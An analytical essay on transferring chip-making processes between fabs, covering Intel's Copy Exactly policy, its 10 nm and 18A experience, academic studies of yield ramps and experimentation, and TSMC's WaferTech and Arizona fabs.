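The Intel Foundation partly funded Terwiesch and Xu's work, and they supported it with Intel's own yield charts, so it is not an independent test of the policy. They noted that Intel had trouble raising yields on its 0.18 micron Pentium in 1999, years after it adopted Copy Exactly, while AMD ramped up a competing chip well and took some of Intel's market. Their model covers a single factory, so it leaves out the advantage of having a matching fab to compare with when something goes wrong. It allows a recipe change to lower costs but never to raise yield directly. It also assumes that enough learning will bring any recipe's yield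 close to 100%, though real recipes are sometimes too poor for that.

### When copying a little is worse than copying nothing

A receiving fab also has to decide how much of the original to copy. In *How Much to Copy?*, Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010) used a computer simulation to study this question for companies in general. They simulated five firms, each with 12 practices that had two possible settings. A firm improved by repeatedly making the best available change to a single practice. When no single change helped, it copied some practices from the best-performing firm and started searching again. Csaszar and Siggelkow varied the number of practices copied from none to all 12, and averaged 1,000 runs for each case.

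When each practice depended on only two others, copying more was generally better in the short run (ten periods). But when each depended on ten others, firms that copied three practices did worse than firms that copied none or most of them, because the three new practices tended to clash with the nine old ones. A firm that had copied only one or two could usually undo the damage, while a firm that had copied ten also got most of the connections between practices. Copying ten was slightly better than copying all 12, because it left the firm some room to find an improvement of its own.

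Intel's second and third production fabs at 1 micron were in roughly this position, because they mixed the new process with their existing practices. The simulation offers a plausible reason for their low yields, though the number three has no special meaning for a fab. The simulated firms also copied practices at random, with no information about which ones belonged together, whereas engineers know at least some of the connections.

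Over 100 periods, the result for tightly linked practices reversed, and firms that copied an intermediate number did best. Clashes among their practices pushed these firms out of an adequate arrangement and made them search more widely. Firms that copied everything settled on the current leader's practices, and no firm found anything better.

Copying also worked badly between firms that were too different. When only four of the 12 practices had the same effect in every firm, copying nothing was best in the short run. Intel's insistence on the same buildings and tools therefore makes sense, because it makes two sites similar enough that a practice that works at one should work at the other.

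### The 10 nm delay

Intel introduced a new process every two years from 2001 to 2011. At that pace, 14 nm would have arrived in 2013, 10 nm in 2015 and 7 nm in 2017, according to the dates in *Intel’s IDM 2.0* (Jones, 2021), an analyst's account of how Intel lost its lead. But 14 nm arrived in 2014. Intel then planned 10 nm for 2017, but volume production began only in 2019, and by early 2021 Intel expected 7 nm in 2023.

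Jones gives several causes for the trouble at 10 nm. A new generation had traditionally doubled the number of transistors in a given area, but Intel aimed for 2.5 times at 14 nm and 2.7 times at 10 nm. Intel had also planned to print the finest layers with EUV light, but the tools were not ready in time, so it had to use older scanners and build up the fine patterns in several stages.

Intel did this for the two lowest layers of wiring with self-aligned quadruple patterning. The scanner prints a line, and deposition and etching then turn its edges into new lines. Repeating this gives four lines for every one the scanner printed. Extra masks then cut the lines to length, two for one layer and three for the other. Intel also made the wires in these layers from cobalt. Jones knew of no other chipmaker that used either cobalt or quadruple patterning for its wiring. Each was a new source of defects,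 and Intel was introducing both in the same layers, where they could affect each other.

He also suspects that Intel's working habits made the problems harder to solve. It bought tools and developed processes for them in secret, which protected its lead but cut it off from toolmakers that had become good at process development themselves. He had heard that few people at Intel understood the whole process, and that many experienced engineers had left with generous payoffs. SemiAnalysis' *Intel on the Brink of Death* goes further, naming "cultural rot" as the main contributor to the 10 nm problems. These are outsiders' judgements, partly based on hearsay, and are much less well established than the change from EUV to multiple patterning.

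Copy Exactly could not have solved any of this. A perfect copy of a fab has the same yield as the original, good or bad. If a development fab has two fatal defects per square centimetre, about 14% of 1 square centimetre chips will work, both there and in every fab that copies it. More fabs would give engineers more wafers to study, but each wafer would take just as long to process, so each learning cycle would be no shorter. Intel would also have to make every correction in every fab.

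Terwiesch and Xu's assumption that any recipe can approach 100% yield fails here. Practice makes engineers better at running a quadruple-patterned layer, but if the layer's design leaves too little room for error, someone has to redesign it, which is development work.

Intel seems to have had trouble judging which techniques were ready. After relying on EUV too early at 10 nm, it considered the technology immature and designed 7 nm to use little of it. By 2021 EUV had improved, and Intel announced that it had simplified the 7 nm process by doubling the number of EUV layers. TSMC and Samsung had meanwhile moved in smaller, more frequent steps, which Jones thinks lowered their risk and helped them learn faster.

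### Old tools, lost ideas and copied faults

The 10 nm delay worsened one drawback of Copy Exactly, though Jones doesn't blame the policy for the delay itself. Intel fixed the tool set for 14 nm in about 2012 and was still adding capacity for that process in 2020, so it was equipping production lines to match tools about eight years old while toolmakers were selling newer and better models. If 10 nm had arrived on time, Intel would have needed much less new 14 nm capacity so late.

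People in the industry had complained about this long before. Terwiesch and Xu quote Bernie Wood, a marketing director at an equipment vendor, who said in 2000 that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". Wood had new tools to sell, but his description was probably fair. Intel answered that it could introduce better tools through the development fab. This works well for a process one or two years old. By the eighth year, the development fab has probably moved on to later generations, and its staff may not have time to test a new etching tool for the old process.

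Other critics have objected to the policy's effect on staff. The manufacturing blogger Kevin Meyer called it "the McDonald's of manufacturing" and complained that it turned factory workers into zombies. He was reacting to an Intel plant manager who said the copying extended to how people interact with the machines. But Intel's rules did let production engineers propose improvements, and Intel argued that matched fabs had more engineers working on each step because they could divide up the problems and share the solutions.

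Good ideas therefore need not go to waste, but exact copying still limits experimentation. In Csaszar and Siggelkow's simulation, firms that copied nearly everything tried fewer arrangements than firms that copied a moderate number. If all of Intel's fabs change at the same time, Intel can never compare two versions of the process running side by side at full volume. Intel later began trying improvements at one site before spreading them, which allows some comparison, but only of changes that somebody has already thought of.

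A copied factory also has the original's faults. Intel treated this as an advantage, since a weakness in the process would show up everywhere and one fix would work at every site. But somebody has to notice the weakness first. If a poorly chosen cleaning step lowers yield by five points at every fab, comparing the fabs won't reveal the problem. A fab with a different cleaning step might have exposed it by getting a higher yield. Intel's claim to be its own second source has a similar limit. Identical factories protect customers against a fire or flood at one site, but not against a reliability fault in the process itself.

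### 18A in Oregon and Arizona

Intel's most recent large transfer is of its 18A process, from Oregon to Fab 52, a new factory in Chandler, Arizona. Intel announced in 2024 that it had built its first two 18A products and booted operating systems on them, and that it planned to begin production in 2025. It also reported a density of less than 0.4 defects per square centimetre. In Refinitiv's transcript *Intel Corp at UBS Global Technology and AI Conference* (December 2024), Intel's manufacturing chief, Naga Chandrasekaran, called this figure "a point in time" and said that many milestones remained.

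By the simple Poisson formula, a defect density of 0.4 per square centimetre gives a yield of 67% for a chip of 1 square centimetre and 4% for one of 8 square centimetres. When the first 18A wafers ran in Arizona, TweakTown repeated rumours that the yield was only 20 to 30%. That figure is hard to interpret without a chip size. It could be consistent with a defect density of 0.4 if the chip was about 3 to 4 square centimetres, or if many chips were failing for reasons other than defects.

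The transfer moved quickly. Intel was installing tools in Fab 52 in January 2025, according to TechPowerUp. In April Intel reported that the first wafers had run there and that volume production would start in Oregon, with Arizona ramping up later in the year. Converge Digest's *Intel Ramps 18A Production at Fab 52* (2025) reported that by October the fab was preparing for high-volume production of Panther Lake, a laptop processor. Intel told investors in January 2026 that it had delivered three Panther Lake models by the end of 2025, two more than it had promised, and that 18A yields were making "steady progress".

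Yields have taken longer. In December 2025 TrendForce, citing CNBC, reported that Intel did not expect them to reach world-class levels until early 2027 and that part of Fab 52 would stand unused until then. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, from mid-2026, still describes some of the fab's capacity as idle, and reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in May that 18A yields were improving by 7 to 8% a month. Whether Tan meant percentage points makes a big difference. After six months, a yield of 50% would reach 75 to 79% if it grew by 7 to 8% of itself each month, but 92 to 98% if it gained 7 to 8 points a month.

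In July 2026, TechSpot reported an unofficial estimate that Oregon and Arizona together produced about 30,000 18A wafers a month, from a process that had become more stable. Jones estimated Intel's 10 nm capacity at around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2021, so 18A was still at a fairly early stage.

None of these figures separates the two sites, so it is hard to judge how well the transfer went. If Arizona has matched Oregon, the copy succeeded, even though both sites still need to improve, whereas a lag in Arizona would mean that something went wrong in the transfer. The public evidence fits either case, though it does show that Intel could get a new factory from tool installation to saleable chips in about a year.

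It also shows that Intel moved 18A before it had finished raising yields, contrary to its late-1980s rule that developers keep a process until yields were high. The pressure to have a product in 2025 may explain this. Engineers had to keep two distant fabs matched while they were still changing the process, because simply freezing it would have left both with poor yields.

### What Intel has said about the policy since 2024

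Intel does not appear to have announced since 2024 whether it will keep Copy Exactly in its old form, loosen it or drop it. The closest it came was in April 2025, when DIGITIMES reported remarks by Chandrasekaran about keeping the fabs consistent by moving expertise between sites. That resembles the old practice of sending hundreds of "seed" employees to the development fab, but it is unclear from the remarks whether the pumps and pipes must still match. According to the Arizona Technology Council, Chandrasekaran had also called for a significant cultural shift at Intel in late 2024, but that was about making chips for outside customers.

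Those customers give Intel a reason to keep its fabs closely matched, because they will want their 18A chips to behave the same whichever site makes them. Old tools could become an issue again. Intel expects another Arizona factory, Fab 62, to be ready around 2028, and Tom's Hardware says it could add 18A capacity. By then the tools in Fab 52 will be about three years old, and Intel's engineers will have to choose between buying the same models and buying better ones.

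## What surveys of many fabs show about yield ramps

Intel chose which of its results to publish, and researchers who collected data from several companies found a wider range of outcomes. Two of their studies use records from the Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing programme at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Robert Leachman and David Hodges. The programme gathered yields, defect densities and other measures from fabs around the world.

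### How far apart the fabs were

*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) used the Berkeley data to estimate the cost of low initial yields. It compared eight processes for making 4-megabit DRAM memory chips, which customers treat as interchangeable. It assumed every process cost $1,000 per wafer, or about $15 per chip, and divided the cost per chip by each fab's actual yield. If a fifth of the chips fail, each good one costs 25% more than if none had failed.

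One company that entered the market early with poor yields paid almost $14 more for each good chip than the best of the eight fabs, which roughly doubled its costs. The worst process started with a penalty of $1,466 per chip, and on the same assumptions only about one chip in 100 worked. The gaps narrowed but remained after three years. Chipmakers bought many of their tools from the same suppliers, so access to equipment probably explains little of the gaps, though the figures don't show how closely the eight fabs' tools matched.

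The price of a new memory chip falls steeply, and Appleyard and colleagues estimated that companies lost more by entering the market late than by starting with poor yields. A chipmaker can therefore do better by starting production before its process is ready, as Intel did with 18A. The estimate leaves out the harm that a troubled process does to other products in the same fab, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of starting early.

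The wider Berkeley sample also covered logic chips and chips made to order. Fabs that began a new process with a very high defect density found it hard to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes of the time. The bad start may not have caused the later trouble, because a fab with weak engineering would both start badly and improve slowly.

### Engineering effort and volume

Economists usually draw a learning curve by plotting cost against the total number of units a company has made. This suggests that experience comes automatically with production. Hatch and Mowery tested the idea on defect densities from the Berkeley fabs, and published the final version as *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998). They found that volume was only part of the explanation. Fabs improved faster when they assigned more engineers to experiments and organised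 problem-solving, particularly on faults in which a step strays outside its physical limits. (Stray particles are the other main kind of fault.)

They also found that some accumulated knowledge is lost when a process moves, because part of what engineers learn applies only where they learned it. Three practices were associated with better results after a transfer: having a dedicated development fab, putting it near the receiving fab, and using the same equipment in both. These findings support Copy Exactly with evidence from outside Intel. The link with distance also suggests that engineers carried knowledge between the sites that the equipment did not.

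The evidence is only correlational. Companies that paid for duplicate tools may have been better run in other ways, and large differences between companies remained after Hatch and Mowery controlled for these practices. The practices also explained much less among makers of custom chips, who changed their processes often and in small steps. Even with identical tools, a DRAM maker's development fab ran too few wafers to reproduce the conditions of a huge production fab. Some DRAM makers therefore moved processes to production early and finished developing them there.

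A new process also slowed progress on the older processes around it, because engineers stopped working on those to fix the new one. A company that measures only the new process's yield will therefore underestimate the losses from a bad transfer.

### Learning from other companies' chips

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, asked how much a company learns from its own output and how much from everyone else's. They used quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They defined a company's experience, E, as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of its rivals', and let the data set the fraction. It came out at about 0.3, with little difference between domestic and foreign rivals:

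E = own output + 0.3 × others' output

Costs fell by about 20% each time a company's experience (E) doubled. A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made elsewhere. But the rest of the industry usually made more than three times as many chips as any single company, so most companies gained more experience in total from others' output than from their own.

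The formula describes how costs fall once a company has a working process, and it leaves out most of the difficulty of getting one. Every company in the data had already made DRAMs good enough to sell, and the analysis uses a separate constant for each company to account for lasting differences, such as earlier research. The formula is therefore far too optimistic for a newcomer without a working process. Suppose ten companies have each made 10 million chips. Each has an experience of 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million, while a newcomer that has made nothing has 0.3 × 100 = 30 million, so the newcomer's costs would start only about 7% higher.

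Another weakness is that Irwin and Klenow had no cost figures and inferred costs from market prices and each company's market share. Output also rises over time, which makes it hard to separate learning from general technical progress. When they added a time trend, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%.

They also could not test transfers, because their data covered companies, not plants. They quote IBM engineers who wrote in 1982 that their plants in Germany and Vermont regularly compared yields on the same memory chip and quickly shared any improvement. They also quote a study of Japanese chipmakers that found learning only partly transferable between plants. Both accounts could be right, because the IBM engineers were describing two plants that made the same chip and deliberately compared yields, and Hatch and Mowery found that knowledge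 transfers better between similar plants.

Volume and engineering effort can also rise together, because a fab that makes more wafers has more data to study and more money for engineers. Costs can therefore track volume closely even if the engineers' work is what reduces them. If so, a fab's staff would learn little from running wafers without studying them.

Experience with one generation of DRAM clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64-kilobit chips, seven new companies entered and five left. Newcomers could evidently catch up in the early 1980s, but processes then had far fewer steps than they do today.

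### How long it takes to build and ramp up a fab

In *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance* (2008), Salomon and Martin measured how long companies took to build each memory-chip plant and get it running. Companies with more experience took less time, and so did companies that built after the industry as a whole had gained experience. Projects abroad took longer, as did those using the newest technology. Construction was also faster when companies faced rivals with better technology, but only up to a point.

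The delay abroad fits the Berkeley finding about distance, though a foreign project can also be slow because of permits, unfamiliar builders or a lack of local suppliers. Since the study measures the whole project, it can't show how much of the delay comes from missing process knowledge. It suggests that an inexperienced company building a leading-edge fab in another country should expect to take longer than an established one building at home.

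Less evidence is available for recent fabs. The Berkeley DRAM figures are from the early 1990s, and public information about current processes comes mostly from announcements by individual companies. Semiconductor Digest's *Accelerated time to market for future 300-mm fabs*, written before such fabs were common, set targets for a fast project of first silicon within 12 months of starting the design, first shipments within 15, and full output at mature yields within 24. Intel's Fab 52 took about 12 months, half the plan's total, just to get from tool installation to saleable chips.

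### Why able engineers learn slowly

To tell whether a change has helped, engineers must distinguish its effect from the ordinary variation in yield between wafers. In *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (2011), Bohn and Lapré describe this problem using a signal-to-noise ratio, the true effect of a change divided by the standard deviation of the results.

Suppose yields vary from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 percentage points, and a change really does raise the average yield by 2 points (δ). The engineers want only a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. The number of wafers they need in each group is

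n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

which comes to about 390. The figure 1.96 sets the 5% risk and 0.84 the 80% chance. With a second group of 390 made the old way, the experiment takes about 31 lots of 25 wafers. Bohn and Lapré give an example of a development project with a weekly quota of five ordinary lots and two "hot" lots, which go to the front of every queue. This one question would use up the project's whole quota for four and a half weeks. Even the hot lots generally take more than a month to produce a result.

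A single lot would be much cheaper. In another of their examples, engineers split 24 wafers, treating 14 by a new method and 10 by the old one. With the same variation as before, this trial would detect a 2-point gain less than 8% of the time. In almost a third of such trials, the wafers made by the better method would have the lower average yield. The measured gain would have to exceed 8 points to be statistically significant, so engineers who detected the gain would think it at least four times as large as it was.

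Small experiments are also a poor way to sort good ideas from useless ones. Suppose engineers try 100 changes, of which ten raise yield by 2 points and 90 do nothing. If they test each change on one split lot, they will on average adopt fewer than one of the good changes and two or three useless ones. With 390 wafers in each group, they would find about eight of the ten good changes and still adopt two or three useless ones. Real sets of ideas are probably worse, since most changes to a mature process do harm.

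The required number of wafers depends on the square of the noise and of the effect, so small changes in either matter a great deal:

| Standard deviation | True gain | Wafers in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 points | 98 |
| 10 points | 2 points | 392 |
| 10 points | 1 point | 1,570 |
| 5 points | 2 points | 98 |
| 2 points | 2 points | 16 |

This helps explain why yield ramps flatten. Engineers can find a fault that lowers yield by 20 percentage points with a handful of wafers. Once they have fixed the big faults, each remaining one lowers yield by less and takes many more wafers to find.

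Engineers can reduce the noise by comparing wafers that have nearly everything else in common. If they put both treatments in every lot and compare wafers within each lot, the differences between lots cancel. When those differences account for three quarters of the variation, the number of wafers needed in each group falls from 392 to 98. When they account for 90%, it falls to 39.

Measuring sooner can help even more. Bohn and Lapré describe a process with 30 layers that takes two days per layer, in which engineers suspect a fault in layer 10. If they split a lot just before that layer and run it to the end, they wait 42 days, and their result includes random variation from all 30 layers. If a test structure on the wafer can reveal the fault right after layer 10, they have an answer in a few days, with much less noise. But the engineers must already know what to measure and be confident that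 no later step interacts with the change. This is easiest for faults they understand well.

Experiments in an artificial setting can mislead for a similar reason. At Bekaert, a Belgian maker of steel wire, factories that used results from the central research laboratory improved more slowly on average, because the laboratory was too unlike a full production line. Bekaert had more success with a special learning line inside a working factory, but three other lines set up for the same purpose struggled to repeat that success.

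Fabs can also study the wafers they are already making, which costs little and gives very large samples, but makes it hard to identify causes. If wafers from one etching tool have lower yields, the tool may be the cause, or it may happen to receive the lots that have waited longest. Engineers therefore test any proposed fix in a controlled experiment before relying on it.

How well a fab handles all this seems to matter a great deal. At one chipmaker, Bohn and Lapré found that the output needed to raise yield by 10 points varied more than 20-fold. They attributed this to a combination of better systems for running experiments, knowledge carried over from other products, and having more resources for experiments at some times than at others. Better ideas, from people or AI, would also save wafers, but fabs would still need enough wafers to confirm them.

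### Experiments take wafers from production

Experiments use time on tools that could be making chips to sell. Christian Terwiesch and Roger Bohn studied this conflict in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (2001). Chips fetch their highest prices early in the ramp, so experiments cost the most in lost sales then, but an early improvement also benefits more wafers.

Suppose a fab starts 5,000 wafers a week at a yield of 50%, and runs the 785-wafer experiment described above without selling any of those wafers. It loses as many good chips as about 390 perfect wafers would hold. A 2-point yield gain adds the equivalent of 100 perfect wafers a week, so at constant prices it makes up the loss in about four weeks.

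But with a cycle time of 14 weeks, the results take 14 weeks to arrive, and the first improved wafers take another 14. If prices fall by 1% a week in the meantime, the payback period grows to a little over five weeks, which still makes the experiment a good investment. If only one idea in ten works, though, the fab has to run ten experiments for each gain and needs about 73 weeks of improved production to recover the cost. For a chip with a life of two or three years, that leaves little time to profit from the improvement.

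At a yield of 20%, the fab would make up for the good chips lost to the same ten experiments in about 23 weeks, because it would lose fewer of them. Experiments therefore sacrifice the fewest good chips when yield is lowest. Under some conditions, the best plan in Terwiesch and Bohn's model is to run only experiments at first and then switch entirely to production. Real fabs switch more gradually. According to Bohn and Lapré, they normally begin a new process with experiments alone, then cut them to a small share of output, such as 5%, and stop near the end of the product's life.

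A receiving fab has much less room for this. It usually has to earn money soon after it opens, and every fault from the transfer adds to the experiments it must run.

### Learning by watching

A new fab can avoid some of these experiments if its staff learn from people who have already done them. Letmathe and Rößler (2019), in *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups*, tested part of this idea in a laboratory, where they could control what each participant had seen. They found that experience from one production ramp-up helped with the next, and that people learned new tasks better when they could observe and imitate others.

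This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of companies, but it comes from a much simpler setting. It probably applies best to physical work that a newcomer can see, such as rebuilding a vacuum chamber or handling a fragile part, but not to conditions nobody has noticed, like Intel's rinse water.

Diagnosis is harder to learn by watching than a physical skill is. An apprentice who copies a movement can usually tell within minutes whether it worked, but an engineer who watches a colleague choose between two explanations for a bad lot may wait weeks to learn which was right. Intel's "seed" employees spent more than a year in Oregon, long enough to follow several lots from the first step to the final test.

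## TSMC's American fabs, from WaferTech to Arizona

The surveys linked distance to poorer transfers and foreign sites to slower projects. But they mostly compared one company with another, so a fab abroad could look bad because its owner was badly run. TSMC offers a closer comparison because it has taken Taiwanese processes to the United States twice, about 25 years apart. Its founder later called the first attempt, WaferTech, a nightmare. The second, in Arizona, started late but seems to have matched Taiwan's yields within months of its first wafers.

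### WaferTech

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. In the mid-1990s some of its customers were urging it to add capacity, and three of them, Altera, Analog Devices and Integrated Silicon Solution, joined it in an American venture called WaferTech. TSMC (1996) announced in July of that year that the partners had broken ground on a $1.2 billion fab in Camas, Washington. WaferTech was to operate as an independent company with its own president, although TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, was chairman of both companies.

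WaferTech shipped its first production-qualified chips earlier than planned, according to TSMC's *WaferTech, First U.S. Pure-play Foundry Ships Production Qualified Product ahead of Plan*. WaferTech expected to introduce a 0.25 micron process in the last quarter of 1998 and a 0.18 micron process in 1999.

Chang nonetheless remembered the early years as "a series of ugly surprises". TSMC had expected costs similar to those in Taiwan, an expectation Chang later called "extremely naive". *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that nearly every cost exceeded its estimate, and that relations between WaferTech's managers and TSMC's headquarters became strained. TSMC sent in its senior vice president of operations, Steve Tso. The fab took four years to run normally, and its profit margin on identical products was still 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan.

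In a 2022 speech, Chang said that TSMC had run into cost, people and cultural problems, and that "the dream fulfilled became a nightmare fulfilled". WaferTech's independence may have contributed to these problems. Intel had found in the 1980s that plants with their own managers, tools and recipes diverged, and WaferTech's managers also had three outside shareholders to satisfy.

Those shareholders soon began to leave. When the partners restructured the venture in December 1998, TSMC raised its stake from about 57% to 68%, while Analog Devices cut its stake from 18% to 4% (TSMC, 1998). Two years later, TSMC set aside up to $500 million to buy almost all the remaining shares (The Register, *TSMC to spend $500m on US subsidiary*, 2000). WaferTech is still running and has been called TSMC Washington since 2023.

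The plant's costs never came down to Taiwan's level. In 2022 Chang said that it still had about a thousand workers and that its costs were about 50% higher, according to PC Gamer's *TSMC founder Morris Chang believes US based chip production will be an 'exercise in futility'*. This fits the earlier margin figure if "20 to 25%" means percentage points. For example, if a wafer sold for $1,000 and cost $450 to make in Taiwan, it would cost $675 to make in Camas, and the margin would fall from 55% to 32.5%, a drop of 22.5 points.

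WaferTech therefore seems to have done better as a process transfer than as an investment. Chang blamed costs, people and culture, and a fab with a badly copied process would have had trouble shipping qualified chips ahead of schedule. Poor yields could still account for some of the extra cost.

Even if it is copied well, a single distant fab also can't easily share engineers and machines with other plants, as TSMC's fabs in Taiwan could. An unnamed TSMC executive, quoted in The Columbian's *WaferTech corporate parent sees no US chip making*, said that one or two plants in any foreign country would not offer the same benefit. At the time, TSMC's most advanced process was 20 nm and the company had no plans for another American fab.

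### Arizona's first fab

That changed on 15 May 2020, when TSMC (2020) announced a fab in Arizona that would process 20,000 wafers a month using its 5 nm technology. It planned to spend about $12 billion by 2029, start construction in 2021 and begin production in 2024. Chang, who had retired two years before the announcement, later said that TSMC was building the fab at the urging of the American government.

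TSMC later chose its 4 nm process, a refinement of 5 nm, for the site. It held a ceremony in December 2022 to mark the arrival of the first tools, but then fell behind schedule. *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push* (Hawkins, 2024) reports that the company could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and that workers had problems with safety and management. TSMC postponed full production from 2024 to 2025, and reached an agreement with the construction unions in late 2023.

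The first people in short supply were therefore those who knew how to build a fab. Installers have to connect each tool to its gases, water, drains and power, and at Intel a hose of the wrong length was enough to ruin a process. In Taiwan, TSMC hires specialist contractors directly for each part of a project, while many other chipmakers pay one firm to deliver a complete plant. TSMC has worked with some of its contractors for a decade or more. According to Patel and colleagues, it brought three Taiwanese construction companies to Arizona to work alongside two American ones.

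The fab ran its first engineering wafers in April 2024, 16 months after the ceremony. In October TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still expected volume production to start in early 2025. But according to SemiWiki, TSMC has since said the fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. By that account, the delay was shorter than TSMC had warned, and production began in the year the company had originally promised.

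Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, as reported in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). A wafer holds about 640 chips of 1 square centimetre, and at a yield of 90% about 576 work. If Apple's chips averaged that size, making them would take about 14,500 wafers a month, or over 70% of the capacity TSMC announced in 2020. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the chips are for watches and are likely smaller.

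### The four-point yield claim

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's American division, said on a webinar that the share of usable chips in Phoenix was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to a participant cited by Hawkins. A TSMC spokesperson declined to comment directly on the remark. Hawkins's report doesn't include the yields themselves or the products Cassidy was comparing.

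If the fabs were making the same chips, this would be a remarkable result, because a new fab would have outperformed the fabs its process came from. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, raising the yield from 86.5% to 90.5% means cutting the defect density from 0.145 to 0.1 per square centimetre, or by almost a third.

Patel and colleagues give a more mundane explanation, which is chip size. Most of the chips Arizona made early on were around 1 square centimetre. They were Apple phone processors and chiplets for AMD (small chips that AMD combines into larger processors). TSMC's fab in Tainan was also making Nvidia AI processors of nearly 8 square centimetres. At the same defect density of 0.1, the Poisson formula used earlier gives a yield of about 90% for the smaller chips and 45% for the larger ones.

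The effect on Taiwan's average depends on how many of its wafers carried large chips. The table below shows the defect density Arizona, making only small chips, would need for its yield to be four points higher than Taiwan's average. It assumes that Taiwan had a defect density of 0.1 and made only these two sizes, and that its average was taken across wafers.

| Share of Taiwan's wafers with large chips | Taiwan's average yield | Arizona's yield | Arizona's defect density |
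|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 0.057 |
| 5% | 88.2% | 92.2% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 85.9% | 89.9% | 0.106 |
| 20% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 0.158 |
| 30% | 76.8% | 80.8% | 0.213 |

If about 9% of Taiwan's wafers carried large chips, chip size would explain the whole difference in yield. If the share was any larger, Arizona must have had more defects than Taiwan. At 20%, Arizona could have had 58% more defects than Taiwan and still reported the higher yield.

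These numbers depend on how TSMC calculated its average. A wafer holds only about an eighth as many large chips as small ones, so large chips count for less if the company pooled all its chips. In that case, over 40% of Taiwan's wafers would have to carry large chips to explain a four-point difference. The model for strongly clustered defects raises the 9% to about 11%. But Taiwan would not need to make any large chips if its ordinary ones were somewhat bigger, averaging 1.45 square centimetres.

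Cassidy may also have compared the same product at both sites, which would rule out this explanation. Arizona would still have had some advantages, since its tools were new, it was making few wafers, and its engineers could give each problem more attention than engineers at a busy fab could. In 2026, the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* made the more modest claim that yields were "comparable" to Taiwan's, so it seems safest to treat the result as a match.

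A match is still impressive, because the engineers had so little time to learn. About 28 weeks passed between the start of April 2024 and Cassidy's webinar. If a 4 nm wafer takes as long as the 12 to 17 weeks estimated earlier for 5 nm, they could have used the results of one batch of finished wafers to improve a second, but hardly a third. They must have started with most of what TSMC's engineers in Taiwan already knew. By comparison, Intel's new 0.8-micron factory took about a year to match the fab it was copying.

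TSMC made this easier by transferring a mature process. Its 4 nm process had been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years, so engineers there had already found most of the faults. Intel, by contrast, moved 18A to Arizona while it was still working on the process's yield.

TSMC brought experienced engineers from Taiwan to Phoenix, and American recruits trained in its Taiwanese fabs, often for a year or more, much as Intel's "seed" employees had trained in Oregon. The scarcity of experienced Taiwanese engineers limits how many foreign fabs TSMC can start at once. When rumours circulated in 2025 that TSMC might build a fab in the United Arab Emirates, Patel and colleagues thought such a project could have slowed Arizona by competing for the same staff.

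As with Intel's transfers, the yield doesn't show how much the mature process and the experienced people each contributed.

### The fabs that follow

TSMC first planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026, then delayed it to 2027 or 2028. Builders finished the structure in 2025. In January 2026 the company moved its target from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). By October it was installing tools and had narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report with a transcript of TSMC's earnings call.

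The second fab will run TSMC's 3 nm process. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the first tools would arrive in the fourth quarter. If TSMC meets its target, the fab will go from tool installation to volume production in about a year or less, compared with roughly two years for the first. Some of the improvement would come from avoiding another labour dispute. But the site now also has installers, technicians and engineers who have done the job before, and engineers can compare the new fab with a working one next door.

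The process will again be old by TSMC's standards, because 3 nm production began in Taiwan at the end of 2022. Construction of the third fab began in April 2025, and its tools are due to arrive in September 2027. TSMC wants the fab to make chips on its 2 nm process and the following generation, A16, by the end of the decade. TSMC started volume production at 2 nm in Taiwan in late 2025, so Arizona will probably still be several years behind.

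TSMC was preparing the site of a fourth fab by July 2026 and broke ground on the fifth on 4 December, without giving a production date. At the ceremony, President Donald Trump put the company's total investment at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters that the total was still $265 billion, because Wei had been referring to $100 billion that the company had already announced in July (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The plan now covers 12 fabs and packaging plants (which assemble finished chips) and a research centre.

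With several fabs on one site, TSMC could move engineers and tools between them, as it does in Taiwan. This would partly solve the problem of the isolated plant that its executive described in the WaferTech years. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas and has discussed using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's chip project, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such plant.

### Contaminated gas and distant suppliers

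In 2025 an outage at a plant run by the industrial gas company Linde caused the worst publicly known production accident at TSMC's Arizona fab. The outage sent impure gas into the fab, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars, according to Patel and colleagues. They cite the journalist Tim Culpan, who put the fab's third-quarter profit at $1.4 million, down from $140 million in the quarter before. TSMC uses in-house systems to supply gas to its Taiwanese fabs, but in Arizona it buys this service from Linde.

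That is a fall of 99%, but the accident may not explain all of it, since a company preparing to open a second fab has other rising costs. TSMC hasn't published the details of the accident, but contaminated gas is especially damaging because it can reach many tools at once, while a fault in one etching tool affects only the wafers that pass through it.

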